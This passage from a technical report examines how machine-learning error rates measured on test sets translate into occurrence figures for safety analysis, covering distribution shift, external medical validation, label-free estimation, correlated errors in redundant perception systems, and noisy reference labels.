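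The sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point, which is too small to explain such drops. The developers also did not seem to have tuned their models too closely to the old test images, because the most recent models should then have lost the most accuracy, and they generally lost less than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the drop in accuracy to how the new test set was built. Recht's team had matched new images to old ones by the share of annotators who agreed that an image showed its label. With about ten annotators per image, some ambiguous images scored high by luck and were selected for the new set. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 annotators about each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old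 set and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

The correction eases the worry that the models had merely memorised a benchmark, but it is less reassuring for a safety analyst, because the models still got the harder images wrong. About eight points of accuracy depended on a detail of image selection that an FMEA team would be unlikely to list as a driving condition.

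### When the better model stays better

Recht and colleagues also found that the models ranked in almost the same order of accuracy on the new images. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined this pattern in more than 3,000 trained models. When each model's accuracy on new data was plotted against its accuracy on old data, on suitably rescaled axes, the points usually fell close to a straight line. For 219 models tested on the new ImageNet images, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation.

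A team can use this pattern to choose between two models, but it needs labelled data from the new conditions to locate the line. The pattern also has exceptions. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied their training data ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides of breast tissue from another hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the relationship can reverse when the training labels contain many mistakes, so that the model with the better test score does worse on new data.

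The same tissue slides are one of ten collections in the WILDS benchmark, which covers real changes between hospitals, cameras, countries and years. With standard training, accuracy on the slides fell from 93.2% to 70.3% at the new hospital. Three training methods designed for such changes did no better there, with accuracies between 59.5% and 68.4%.

Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops in performance, so their results show how much harm a change in conditions can do, but not how often changes do harm. They left out several real changes that caused no appreciable drop, including one in which a model that recognises objects for self-driving cars moved between locations. They also warn that new conditions can be harder in themselves. To check this for a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs, they added images from the new fields to its training data. Accuracy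 on those fields rose from 49.6% to 63.3%, so collecting more data was a useful control. It did not help a model of police stops in New York, which did no better for the worst-served groups when trained specifically on them.

More recent vision models are trained on so many web images that testers struggle to find anything new to them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) show in *LAION-C* that the blur, noise and compression in an older robustness test already appear in that training data. They created six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures, and tested 58 models. Average accuracy was much lower than on the older test and varied far more between models. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

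A high score on a standard set of distorted images may therefore mean only that the model trained on similar ones. The score can still be right for ordinary blur, which a car will also encounter, but it is poor evidence about conditions absent from both the training data and the test. Tests on the new distortions can't provide an occurrence figure either, because no camera on a road will produce those distortions.

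### Medical models at other hospitals

Medical researchers often test a model on data from another institution, a practice they call external validation. The table shows some of their results, converted to error rates, along with the results for the tissue slides.

| Model and error | Original data | New data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier moved between hospitals, all errors | 7.7% | 8.9% | 1.2 |
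| Skin lesions, missed melanomas | 54.8% | 81.4% | 1.5 |
| Skin lesions, all errors | 18.3% | 34.8% | 1.9 |
| Tissue slides, all errors | 6.8% | 29.7% | 4.4 |
| Scans of older trauma patients, false alarms | 6% | 30% | 5.0 |
| Chest X-rays, all errors | 2.1% | 20.5% | 9.8 |

The first and fifth rows come from *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review in which all six studies found worse results on external data. The skin and chest results come from *NeuroPlast*. The data changed from Vienna to Barcelona for the skin model, and from children in Guangzhou to a collection from Qatar and Bangladesh for the chest model.

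An overall error rate does not show which failure mode has changed. The chest model still detected 99.4% of pneumonia cases in the new collection, but it raised a false alarm for 40.6% of the normal X-rays. In an FMEA, "pneumonia missed" would therefore have an occurrence of 0.6% and "healthy lungs reported as pneumonia" an occurrence of 40.6%. The miss rate of the model for trauma patients also stayed at about 15%, while its false alarms rose sharply.

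Other studies report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* found that every model did worse at other sites, with an average AUC drop of 0.12. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation for Intracranial Hemorrhage* reports that a model for brain scans kept a high AUC of 0.960 at an emergency centre in Iraq but missed 22.6% of positive cases at its default threshold. A stable AUC therefore can't replace a measured miss rate, because the miss rate also depends on the threshold above which the model raises an alarm.

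Most of these results come from researchers who ran a model on another institution's data, not from products in daily use. Many developers skip even this step. Only 18.8% of the studies covered by *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* included external validation. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* distinguishes external tests at a later time, in another place, on another device and in another population, and warns that success in one does not support claims about the others.

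### Estimating error without labels

A hospital that installs a model soon has thousands of new scans but few confirmed diagnoses. Several methods are designed to estimate the error rate from the scans alone.

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating a model's error rate on new data. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 labelled test images wrong. The team sets a confidence threshold so that exactly 50 of the 1,000 images fall below it. If 120 of 1,000 new images fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate is 12%. The 50 test images below the threshold need not be the ones the model got wrong, because only the totals have to match.

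Another way to estimate the error rate on new images is to train a second model on the same data with different random settings and measure how often the two models disagree. Under certain conditions, the disagreement rate equals the error rate. But if both models miss everyone in a wheelchair, they agree on those images, so those misses don't raise the estimate.

In most of the experiments by Garg and colleagues, estimates from thresholded confidence differed from the true accuracy by an average of 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points, and they were usually closer than estimates from agreement. The average discrepancy rose to between about 7 and 18 points when the new images showed unfamiliar varieties of the known classes. Even a discrepancy of 0.4 points is too large for a pedestrian model with an error rate of 0.1%, because it is four times that rate.

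Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of change. A small example shows why. Suppose a simple model reports a person whenever it sees a tall shape. The test set contains 500 people, of whom 450 look tall, and 500 posts, of which 100 look tall. At a new site, 830 of 1,000 unlabelled images show a tall shape, up from 550. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | Test set | More people at the site, but people and posts look as before | More tall shapes, each as likely to be a person as before |
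|---|---|---|---|
| Tall shapes | 550 | 830 | 830 |
| People missed | 50 | 90 | 19 |
| Posts reported as people | 100 | 20 | 151 |
| Total errors | 150 | 110 | 170 |

The images and the model's answers are the same under both explanations, so any method that uses only these must return the same estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong for at least one. The number of missed people differs between the explanations by a factor of almost five, and only labels can show which explanation is correct. When a guideline changes the correct answer but the scans stay the same, these methods detect no change.

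*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 changed datasets with 1,444 models. It scored how well each method ranked the models, from 1 for the correct order through 0 for no relationship to −1 for the reverse order. Thresholded confidence scored 0.993 on the new ImageNet images but only 0.296 on the tissue slides and 0.052 on a set of chest X-rays. Agreement scored −0.637 on the slides, so the models it rated highly tended to be the worse ones. The methods worked well on artificial distortions but often failed on real changes, the kind an occurrence figure has to cover.

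Work from 2026 has not removed the limit. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) addresses only cases where the inputs change but the set of classes stays the same. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that unlabelled data generally cannot show which type of change has occurred. For models that return a set of possible labels, *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that a labelled audit of the new data resolves the ambiguity. The number of labels needed grows with the square of the precision, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many.

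Label-free estimates are still useful as a warning. If the estimated error rate jumps from 5% to 12%, the hospital has good reason to label a sample, but an estimate that stays at 5% does not establish that the true rate is unchanged.

### Limits on where and when the rate applies

Nobody can make an error rate hold in all conditions, so engineers define an operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system may run, then test within it and claim the rate only there. The National Academies give the example of a driver assistance system that works only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. The car can check its position by satellite and the time with a clock, but it may need a learned model to recognise fog, and that model will make mistakes too. The domain is therefore easiest to enforce when simple measurements define its limits. For example, a hospital can restrict a program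 to one type of scanner and check the type automatically.

Even a well-enforced domain changes over time. Monitoring the inputs can reveal a new mix of cases, such as more scans from elderly patients. Detecting a change in the correct answer for the same kind of input takes regular audits with fresh labels, and small audits are slow to detect a problem.

If the hospital checks the program that misses 2% of lesions against 200 confirmed lesions a month, it expects four misses. It might set an alarm to go off at nine or more misses in a month, which would happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the miss rate doubles to 4%, the alarm has about a 40% chance of going off in any one month, so the hospital would wait two and a half months on average for the alarm.

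| Lesions audited per month | Expected misses at 2% | Alarm set at | Miss rate detected in nine months out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 9 | 6.5% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 54 | 3.2% |

With the smaller audit, the miss rate could rise to almost 6.5% and still have more than a one-in-ten chance of going undetected for a month. Anyone who claims that "the rate holds for a year" therefore needs to explain how the hospital would find out if it didn't.

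### Does an input detector only move the question?

Operating limits do not protect against a strange object inside the domain, such as the person with the large mirror. Developers can add a novelty detector, which compares each input with the training data and rejects any that differ too much from it. When an input is rejected, the car slows down, or the hospital sends the scan to a radiologist.

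An obvious objection is that the detector has a miss rate of its own. Let u be the share of encounters that are unfamiliar, d the share of these that the detector rejects, and m the miss rate of the pedestrian model on those that get through. Unfamiliar encounters then add

u × (1 − d) × m

to the overall miss rate. With u at 1%, d at 90% and m at 50%, the addition is 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.5 without the detector if m is the same. The detector does more than move the question, because its miss rate multiplies a share that is already small.

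Nobody can measure d for objects that nobody has thought of. Engineers instead test the detector on unfamiliar objects they have collected and held back from training. The National Academies point out that the result is valid only if these resemble the unfamiliar objects that appear after deployment, which no one can check in advance. If the detector rejects 90% of the collected objects but only 20% of those that appear later, the addition is 0.4 points, and most of the benefit is lost.

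The detector and the model may also fail on the same inputs. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so a detector built on those features can miss what makes an object unusual. The inputs it misses may then be the ones the model is most likely to get wrong. A careful team would set m to 100%, which doubles the first result to 0.1 points, and would estimate d from objects that a separate group chose.

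A detector that rejects 90% of unfamiliar scans might also reject 2% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 scans, 100 of them unfamiliar, it would reject 90 unfamiliar scans and 198 familiar ones. Fewer than a third of the rejected scans would be unfamiliar, and radiologists who learn this may stop looking carefully at rejected scans.

### What to enter in the occurrence column

A team may enter a test-set error rate if it has tested every condition that makes up a significant share of use, knows roughly how common each one is, and has checked that the reference labels still follow the current definition of a correct answer. The entry should state the model version, the operating domain and the period it covers, and it is no longer valid if the developers retrain the model.

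The margin should be based on specific sources of error. In the dry region, the measured miss rate is 2.0% with a standard error of 0.21 points, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 2.4%. Adding the worst case of 0.2 points for unseen conditions, from the earlier Good–Turing estimate, gives 2.6%. The team should not lower this total to account for the detector unless it has independent evidence for d.

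Such a calculation can't be done for a hospital that has supplied no test data. Error rates in the medical table rose by a factor of 1.2 to 9.8, and nobody could have known beforehand which factor would apply. Multiplying by ten would have covered every row but overstated most of them, and the increase at another hospital could be larger still. Labelling a local sample is better. If the program misses 20 of 500 confirmed lesions there, the miss rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 6%. Until the hospital has such a sample, the accurate entry is "unknown", which scores 10 under the AIAG and VDA draft.

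If an error rate has to stay valid over time, the margin added to it also depends on the amount of monitoring. A hospital that audits 200 lesions a month can't rule out a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 6%, so it should enter about 6.5%. The medical scale described earlier rates anything over 5% as "failures inevitable". If the hospital audited 2,000 lesions a month, it could enter 3.2% and avoid that rating without changing the model.

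## Whether successive errors are independent: from errors per image to failures per hour

A program that marks lesions reads each scan once, so its miss rate is already a failure probability per demand. The pedestrian camera's error rate per image can't be used this way, because the car combines several images, or checks the camera against a radar, before it acts. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that a sensing failure should count only if it could lead to a safety incident. The number of camera errors that count depends on whether they are isolated or consecutive.

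### Twelve images of one runway sign

Pai works out how many errors per image are acceptable in a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues analysed an earlier version of the system in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). According to Pai, they allowed the learned part to fail on 4 flights in 10,000, then halved that figure because an average flight passes two such signs. Pai keeps the halved figure as the objective, so the system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

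The system judges 12 images of each sign. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 metres while it brakes. If detection starts 85 metres from the sign, that leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign. The system confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, consecutive or not, so it fails if the model misses the sign in 7 or more.

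Let p be the chance of a miss in one image. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of failure:

P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The sum reaches the objective of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1. The model may thus miss the sign in one image out of ten, although the system may miss only one sign in 5,000.

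To find out how many test samples this requires, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the chance δ that an average over n independent samples differs from the true value by more than ε:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001, which gives 26,393 samples. The inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so this number is pessimistic. Pai notes that a normal approximation could reduce it, and at a miss rate of 0.1 it would be about 6,800. Both calculations require independent samples, so a team can't collect them by filming 2,200 approaches and using 12 images from each.

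Dmitriev and colleagues allowed a miss rate of 0.19. Most of the difference comes from their confirmation rule, which required only five detections. Pai criticises them for using the Poisson distribution with little justification, though they acknowledged that the binomial was more precise. With the five-detection rule, the binomial formula allows a miss rate of about 0.17, and at 0.19 it gives about 4 failures in 10,000 signs, twice the objective.

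### When misses come together

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds look much alike. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with the company Daedalean, describes two ways a model can fail on such a sequence. It may have an isolated weak spot, where changing a single pixel would restore the right answer, so an error on one image is a poor predictor of an error on the next. Or it may be operating where training data were scarce or the task is harder, so further errors are more likely. Tracking filters, which combine results over time, usually assume that errors are uncorrelated, and this second kind of error violates that assumption.

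Aleatory uncertainty can cause clustered errors as well as isolated ones. Fog, for example, lasts for more than one image, and more training data can't restore what it hides. The report therefore oversimplifies when it links isolated errors to aleatory uncertainty and clustered ones to epistemic uncertainty.

The distance a camera moves between two images is a rough guide to how alike they are. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) assume that images from a car are strongly correlated if it has moved less than a metre, and that little correlation remains after ten metres. They call the assumption ad hoc. The aircraft moves about 1.5 metres between images and 19 metres in all, so its 12 images may include only two or three nearly independent views, and low sun or a dirty lens would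 affect all 12.

The table shows how much this matters at a miss rate of 0.1. The figures are this report's calculations, not Pai's, and the correlation is between misses on any two images of the same sign.

| Correlation | Signs not confirmed, beta-binomial model | Signs not confirmed, shared-mode model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 0.00018 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
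| 1 (fully dependent) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the beta-binomial model, each approach to a sign has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 0.1. For a correlation of 0.1, the distribution's parameters are 0.9 and 8.1. Most approaches have a low miss rate, but about three in 1,000 have one above 50%. The system fails to confirm about 8 signs in 1,000, which is about 40 times the objective. If the errors are fully dependent, the system detects a sign in all 12 images or in none, and it fails to confirm one sign in ten.

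The shared-mode model comes from *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), which uses it for AI agents that vote. In this model, all 12 results are the same with a probability equal to the correlation, and otherwise they are independent. At a correlation of 0.01, the failure rate just meets the objective under the beta-binomial model but is five times the objective under the shared-mode model, so even a team that had measured the correlation exactly would not know whether its system was good enough.

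The remedy also depends on the kind of clustering. Suppose the team changes the rule so that two detections in 12 confirm a sign. At a correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial failure probability falls from 0.008 to about 0.00005, well within the objective. In the shared-mode model, the probability stays at 0.01 because the system still fails to confirm signs that the model misses in every image. The looser rule would produce more false warnings.

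### Does random behaviour secure the objective?

Pai accepts that the images are not independent and replies that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirement. To verify the finished system, developers must use real sequences, with whatever correlation they contain. Separating these steps is sound because designers need a target for the model before there is a system to test.

Pai also makes the stronger claim that any system verified to meet the requirements will meet the objective. Pai reasons that at best a system is right every time and at worst it is wrong every time, that random behaviour lies in between, and that the requirements meet the objective under random behaviour.

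The ordering is correct but compares systems with different miss rates. The requirement fixes the miss rate at 0.1, so the comparison should be between systems that all miss one image in ten. Such a system misses 12,000 images in 10,000 sequences. It confirms every sign if it never misses more than two images in a sequence, but fails on about 1,700 signs if its misses are concentrated seven to a sequence. The objective allows two failures. Independent misses cause 0.5 on average and fully dependent misses cause 1,000, so independence is close to the favourable end of the range. The model could miss only about one image in 8,600 if it had to meet the objective under every possible distribution of misses.

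Another of Pai's requirements limits the share of misses in a sequence to 18.7%, which is one standard deviation above the average. This comes closer to controlling clusters, since it allows at most two misses in 12. But about 11% of sequences would contain more than two even if the misses were independent, so developers can't enforce the limit on every sequence.

The objective is secure only because it is the first item on Pai's list, stated as a limit on how often the whole component fails to confirm a sign. Developers have to test that limit directly on complete sequences, and 95% confidence would take about 15,000 separate approaches without a failure. The limit of 0.1 per image is a useful design target, but a model can meet it and still miss one sign in ten.

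### Six channels on a driverless freight train

Engineers can also combine several detectors instead of several images. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates a hazard rate for such a design on a driverless train that travels at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. Its tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3.

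Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras and processors. One uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. The full system has three such modules, and a second voter brakes the train as soon as the modules disagree. Barring hardware and voter faults, the train therefore hits an undetected obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

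The researchers propose this test for the neural network:

1. Sort the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Within a class, one image can change gradually into any other without altering the network's output.
2. Draw random obstacle images until every class has come up at least once. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem. With ten equally common classes, it takes 29 draws on average.
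3. Suppose that there is one more kind of obstacle, which the network overlooks, and give it a probability.
4. Calculate how many draws would very probably include that kind, and extend the test to that number. If none turns up, conclude that the list of classes is complete, with a stated level of confidence.

Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this to simply counting errors, which needs very large samples when errors are rare. But if one obstacle in 1,000 is of the overlooked kind, the team still needs about 3,000 random images for a 95% chance of drawing one. Sorting images into classes may show engineers which kinds the network recognises, but it doesn't reduce the number of images needed.

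The hazard calculation does not use results from this test. It assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, after published reports suggested that neither kind of channel could get below 2%. If the two channels of a module err independently, both miss an obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. The train meets an obstacle, or receives degraded images, twice in 24 hours. The rate for the whole system is then

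(2 / 24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

about 290 times below the tolerable rate. (For a single module, the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the same multiplication gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.) Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reach the same conclusion in an extended version, which adds an upper confidence limit for the remaining error.

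The result depends almost entirely on independence. If one obstacle in 10,000, such as a grey boulder in deep shadow, goes undetected by all six channels, the hazard rate is at least (2 / 24) × 0.0001 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than 80 times the tolerable rate. The system would meet its target only if fewer than about one obstacle in 830,000 went undetected by all six.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of independence. They identify the pixels that led each channel to its answer and apply a chi-squared test, a standard check for association, to the two patterns. If the patterns are related, developers retrain the network or change its structure. The test provides weak evidence about joint errors, because two channels can base their answers on different parts of the boulder and both miss it. Failing to find an association also doesn't prove that there is none. The researchers recognise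 that fog, snow and sandstorms can cause errors in both channels, but expect at least one channel to detect these conditions and stop the train.

They also point out that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy argument only for random hardware faults, so they would seek approval under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. Their claim that the design is already certifiable is too strong, because it relies on an assumed miss rate and an untested assumption of independence.

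### How often networks make the same mistake

Classical studies of software had already found that separately written programs often fail together, because they share a specification and find the same inputs difficult, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) recounts. Measurements on trained models show the same pattern:

| Pair | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two small networks reading letters, same training data and design | 0.8% | 6.5% |
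| Two small networks reading letters, different training data and designs | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| Object detectors YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | about 4% | 15.6% |
| Object detectors FCOS and SSD | about 4% | 7.1% |
| Two AI agents that use the same model | 14.6% | 36.3% |

The letter-reading networks come from Gottschalk and colleagues, and both columns follow from the error rates and correlations they published. For two networks that each fail with a small probability p, and whose failures have correlation ρ, they give the probability that both fail as approximately ρp + p². If p is 0.001 and ρ is 0.5, the result is about 0.0005, so adding the second network only halves the risk, whereas it would reduce the risk a thousandfold if the failures were independent.

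Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation between their errors on letters from 0.71 to 0.58, while a different design or different starting values barely changed it. But each network also made more errors, and both were wrong on the same image as often as before. On small colour photographs, separate training data increased joint errors from about 22% to 26%. A team should therefore judge redundancy by the share of joint errors, since a lower correlation may only mean that each network makes more errors that the other doesn't.

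Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different mistakes. They could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the networks then performed worse. Showing each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, to simulate different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still far from independent. The networks were simple and had error rates of roughly 10% or more, so the correlations may not apply to a good pedestrian detector.

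The object detectors come from *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026), which tested seven models on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections. The table's figures for independent errors are estimates based on the paper's results. Voting cannot correct an error that every model makes. Adding models reduced the share of such errors from 19.4% with one model to 9.6% with two and 4.4% with five. If five models each erred independently on a fifth of objects, all five would err together on only about 0.03%.

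Models with similar designs, such as the two YOLO models, usually shared more errors, but the pair that shared the most was SSD and YOLOv5n, which have different designs. Developers therefore have to measure each combination. Nagao and Machida also ran one model on images from five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. The errors common to all five views were 9.7%, about the same as for two different models sharing one camera.

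The two AI agents in the last row come from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026). They failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions, and both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did. In some missions one agent passed its work to the other, so a mistake could spread, but a control pair with no such link also failed together. Failures were less strongly associated between agents from different vendors, but still far from independent.

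A radar and a camera differ more than two networks do. For example, sun that blinds a camera leaves a radar's distance measurements intact. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), redundancy between such sensors fails when a software fault delays or freezes the data before the system combines them. It also fails when a calibration error shifts the sensors' positions relative to each other while each sensor still appears to work normally. A team that measures only its networks' errors would miss both faults.

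Proving that the correlation between two networks' failures is low enough requires a lot of data. Suppose each network fails once in 1,000 inputs, and both should fail on the same input at most once in a million. The correlation must then be around 0.001 or less. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing this takes roughly as many labelled inputs as testing the pair directly, which is about three million here. Redundancy can make a system safer, but it does little to reduce the data needed to prove a very low failure rate.

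### Counting encounters instead of images

The team can avoid estimating a correlation by applying the confirmation rule to complete recorded encounters. It then multiplies the share of encounters in which the function fails by the number of encounters per hour, as in the earlier calculation for the dry region.

Suppose the pedestrian team records 2,000 encounters of 30 images each, and the model misses the pedestrian in 600 of the 60,000 images, or 1%. The function fails if the model misses the pedestrian in more than half of the images in an encounter. It never fails in the test if the 600 misses are spread over 600 encounters, but it fails in 1% of encounters if they all come from 20 encounters in which the model misses the pedestrian in every image.

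At the dry region's 0.1 encounters per hour, the 20 failures correspond to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 failures per hour. If one in ten again leads to hazardous behaviour, the rate of hazardous behaviour is 10⁻⁴ per hour, 100 times the upper limit for SIL 2. The test without failures is a much more favourable result, although it does not establish a rate of zero. The error per image is the same in both cases.

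An aircraft that encounters two runway signs in a four-hour flight has 0.5 encounters per hour. If misses are independent, the failure rate is 0.5 × 0.00005 = 0.000025 per flight hour. If misses have a correlation of 0.1 in the beta-binomial model, the rate is about 0.004, four times the 0.001 allowed for the whole warning function as a minor failure condition. Meeting the per-image requirement would not show which rate applies.

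Counting encounters instead of images also shows more realistically how much evidence a dataset contains. Avionics News (2023) reports that Daedalean had collected 1.2 million images in 500 hours of flight, including 7,000 encounters with another aircraft. At six images a second for 10 to 20 seconds, each encounter supplies 60 to 120 images. The sample size for estimating how often a detector misses an aircraft altogether is therefore at most 7,000. The company staged these encounters, at an average of 14 per hour, so the frequency of encounters in ordinary flight must come from records of ordinary traffic.

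False alarms need a separate calculation because clustered false detections can cause fewer alarms than scattered ones. If a car brakes whenever its detector reports a person in a single image, 36 scattered false detections in an hour could cause 36 needless stops, while three runs of 12 would cause three. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example of two steps that each fail 5% of the time. At the correlation measured in that paper, the chance that at least one fails is 8.3% instead of 9.75%, but the chance that both fail is 6.7 times higher than if they were independent. Clustered errors may therefore improve the occurrence rating for needless braking in an FMEA but worsen the rating for a missed pedestrian.

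Encounters can depend on each other too. Aircraft that taxi past the same badly lit sign every evening may miss it every time, and 15,000 approaches to 50 signs are much weaker evidence than one approach to each of 15,000 signs. The team should record which sign, street or person each encounter involved and group related encounters when calculating the confidence interval. If most of the failures come from one sign, the airport can light it better.

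## How wrong reference labels limit the error rate that can be measured

A team counts a model's answer as wrong when it differs from a reference label, whether the team is counting single images or whole encounters. That label usually came from an annotator, who may have made a mistake. Test error therefore measures how often the model disagrees with the labels, which equals how often it is wrong only if the labels are right.

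### A nearly perfect model on slightly wrong labels

Suppose that every image either shows a pedestrian or doesn't. The model is wrong on a share e of the images, the labels are wrong on a share q, and the two kinds of error are independent. The model and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, because with only two possible answers, two wrong ones are the same. This gives

observed error = e(1 − q) + q(1 − e) = e + q − 2eq.

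If the label error rate q is 1% and the model's true error rate e is 0.01%, the observed error is 0.0001 + 0.01 − 0.000002 = 0.010098, or about 1.01%. In 99% of the disagreements, the model is right and the label is wrong. A perfect model would have an observed error of 1.00% on the same test.

A team that knows q can solve the formula for the model's error:

e = (observed error − q) / (1 − 2q).

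The calculated e is extremely sensitive to q. If the team believes q is 0.99%, it calculates an e of 0.02%, twice the true value. If it believes q is 1.01%, it calculates an e slightly below zero. To get e to within a tenth of its true value, the team must know q to within about 0.001 percentage points.

If the team estimates q by perfectly relabelling a random sample, it needs about 990,000 images to reduce the standard error to 0.01 percentage points, and the uncertainty in e is still as large as e itself. If the team instead tested the model on those corrected labels, it would measure e directly, with a standard error one-tenth as large. Gottschalk and colleagues put the cost of labelling one driving image between about €0.77 and €22.50, so the sample would cost between about €760,000 and €22 million.

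Noisy labels do much less harm when the model makes more mistakes. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, worked out how many noisy labels are worth one perfect label, assuming a known q and independent errors, and found that the number can be surprisingly low. Comparing the variances for a q of 1% gives these figures:

| True model error | Observed error | Disagreements in which the label is wrong | Noisy labels worth one perfect label |
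|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 8% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 50% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 91% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 99% | 104 |

Medical researchers use the same kind of correction. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for strokes on head scans, kept only the two radiologists' agreed diagnoses, so nobody could measure how often they had disagreed. The researchers recalculated the software's accuracy for a range of assumed error rates in the diagnoses. They also tried 50,000 random combinations of rates and discarded those that produced negative numbers of patients. This shows the uncertainty, but it assumes that the radiologists' errors are independent of the software's.

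### When annotator and model miss the same person

If a model's true error rate is e, the labels' error rate is q, and both are wrong on a share c of the images, the observed error is e + q − 2c. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) show that a spam filter with a true error of 0.5% can have a measured error anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5% when the labels have an error of 6%, depending on how many of the filter's errors coincide with label errors. A filter with twice the true error could have a measured error between 5% and 7%, and so could appear better than the first.

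The danger is greater for pedestrian detection because the miss rate is calculated only from labelled pedestrians. Suppose the test images contain 10,000 pedestrians and the annotators overlook 100 of them. If the model's misses are unrelated to the annotators', the other 9,900 are a fair sample and the measured miss rate is right on average. The only harm is that the test records a false alarm whenever the model finds one of the 100 unlabelled pedestrians.

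Now suppose the 100 unlabelled pedestrians are small and distant, and the model misses all of them plus one labelled pedestrian. The measured miss rate is 1 in 9,900, or 0.01%, but the true miss rate is 101 in 10,000, or 1.01%. Testing on more images labelled the same way would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure.

The model and the reference labels are likely to be wrong on the same cases, because the model usually learned from labels produced under the same instructions. A team therefore can't assume that imperfect labels will make it overestimate the model's error rate. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that an imperfect reference can make a test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the test and the reference are wrong on the same patients.

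### Ten well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how many labels are wrong in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they first used a method called confident learning to find suspicious ones:

1. A trained model gives each test example a probability for every class. The model must not have trained on that example.
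2. From these probabilities, the method estimates how often examples of each class carry the label of another. This gives an estimated number of wrong labels.
3. The method ranks the examples by how far the probability of the given label falls short of the strongest alternative, and flags that number of the most doubtful ones.

The method assumes that mislabelling depends only on the true class. It allows for a tiger being labelled "cheetah" more often than "CD player", but it assumes that a blurred image of a tiger is no more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. This is a poor assumption for distant pedestrians, who are harder to label correctly than nearby ones.

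Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest collections. Each worker chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it, which happened for 51% of the flagged examples on average.

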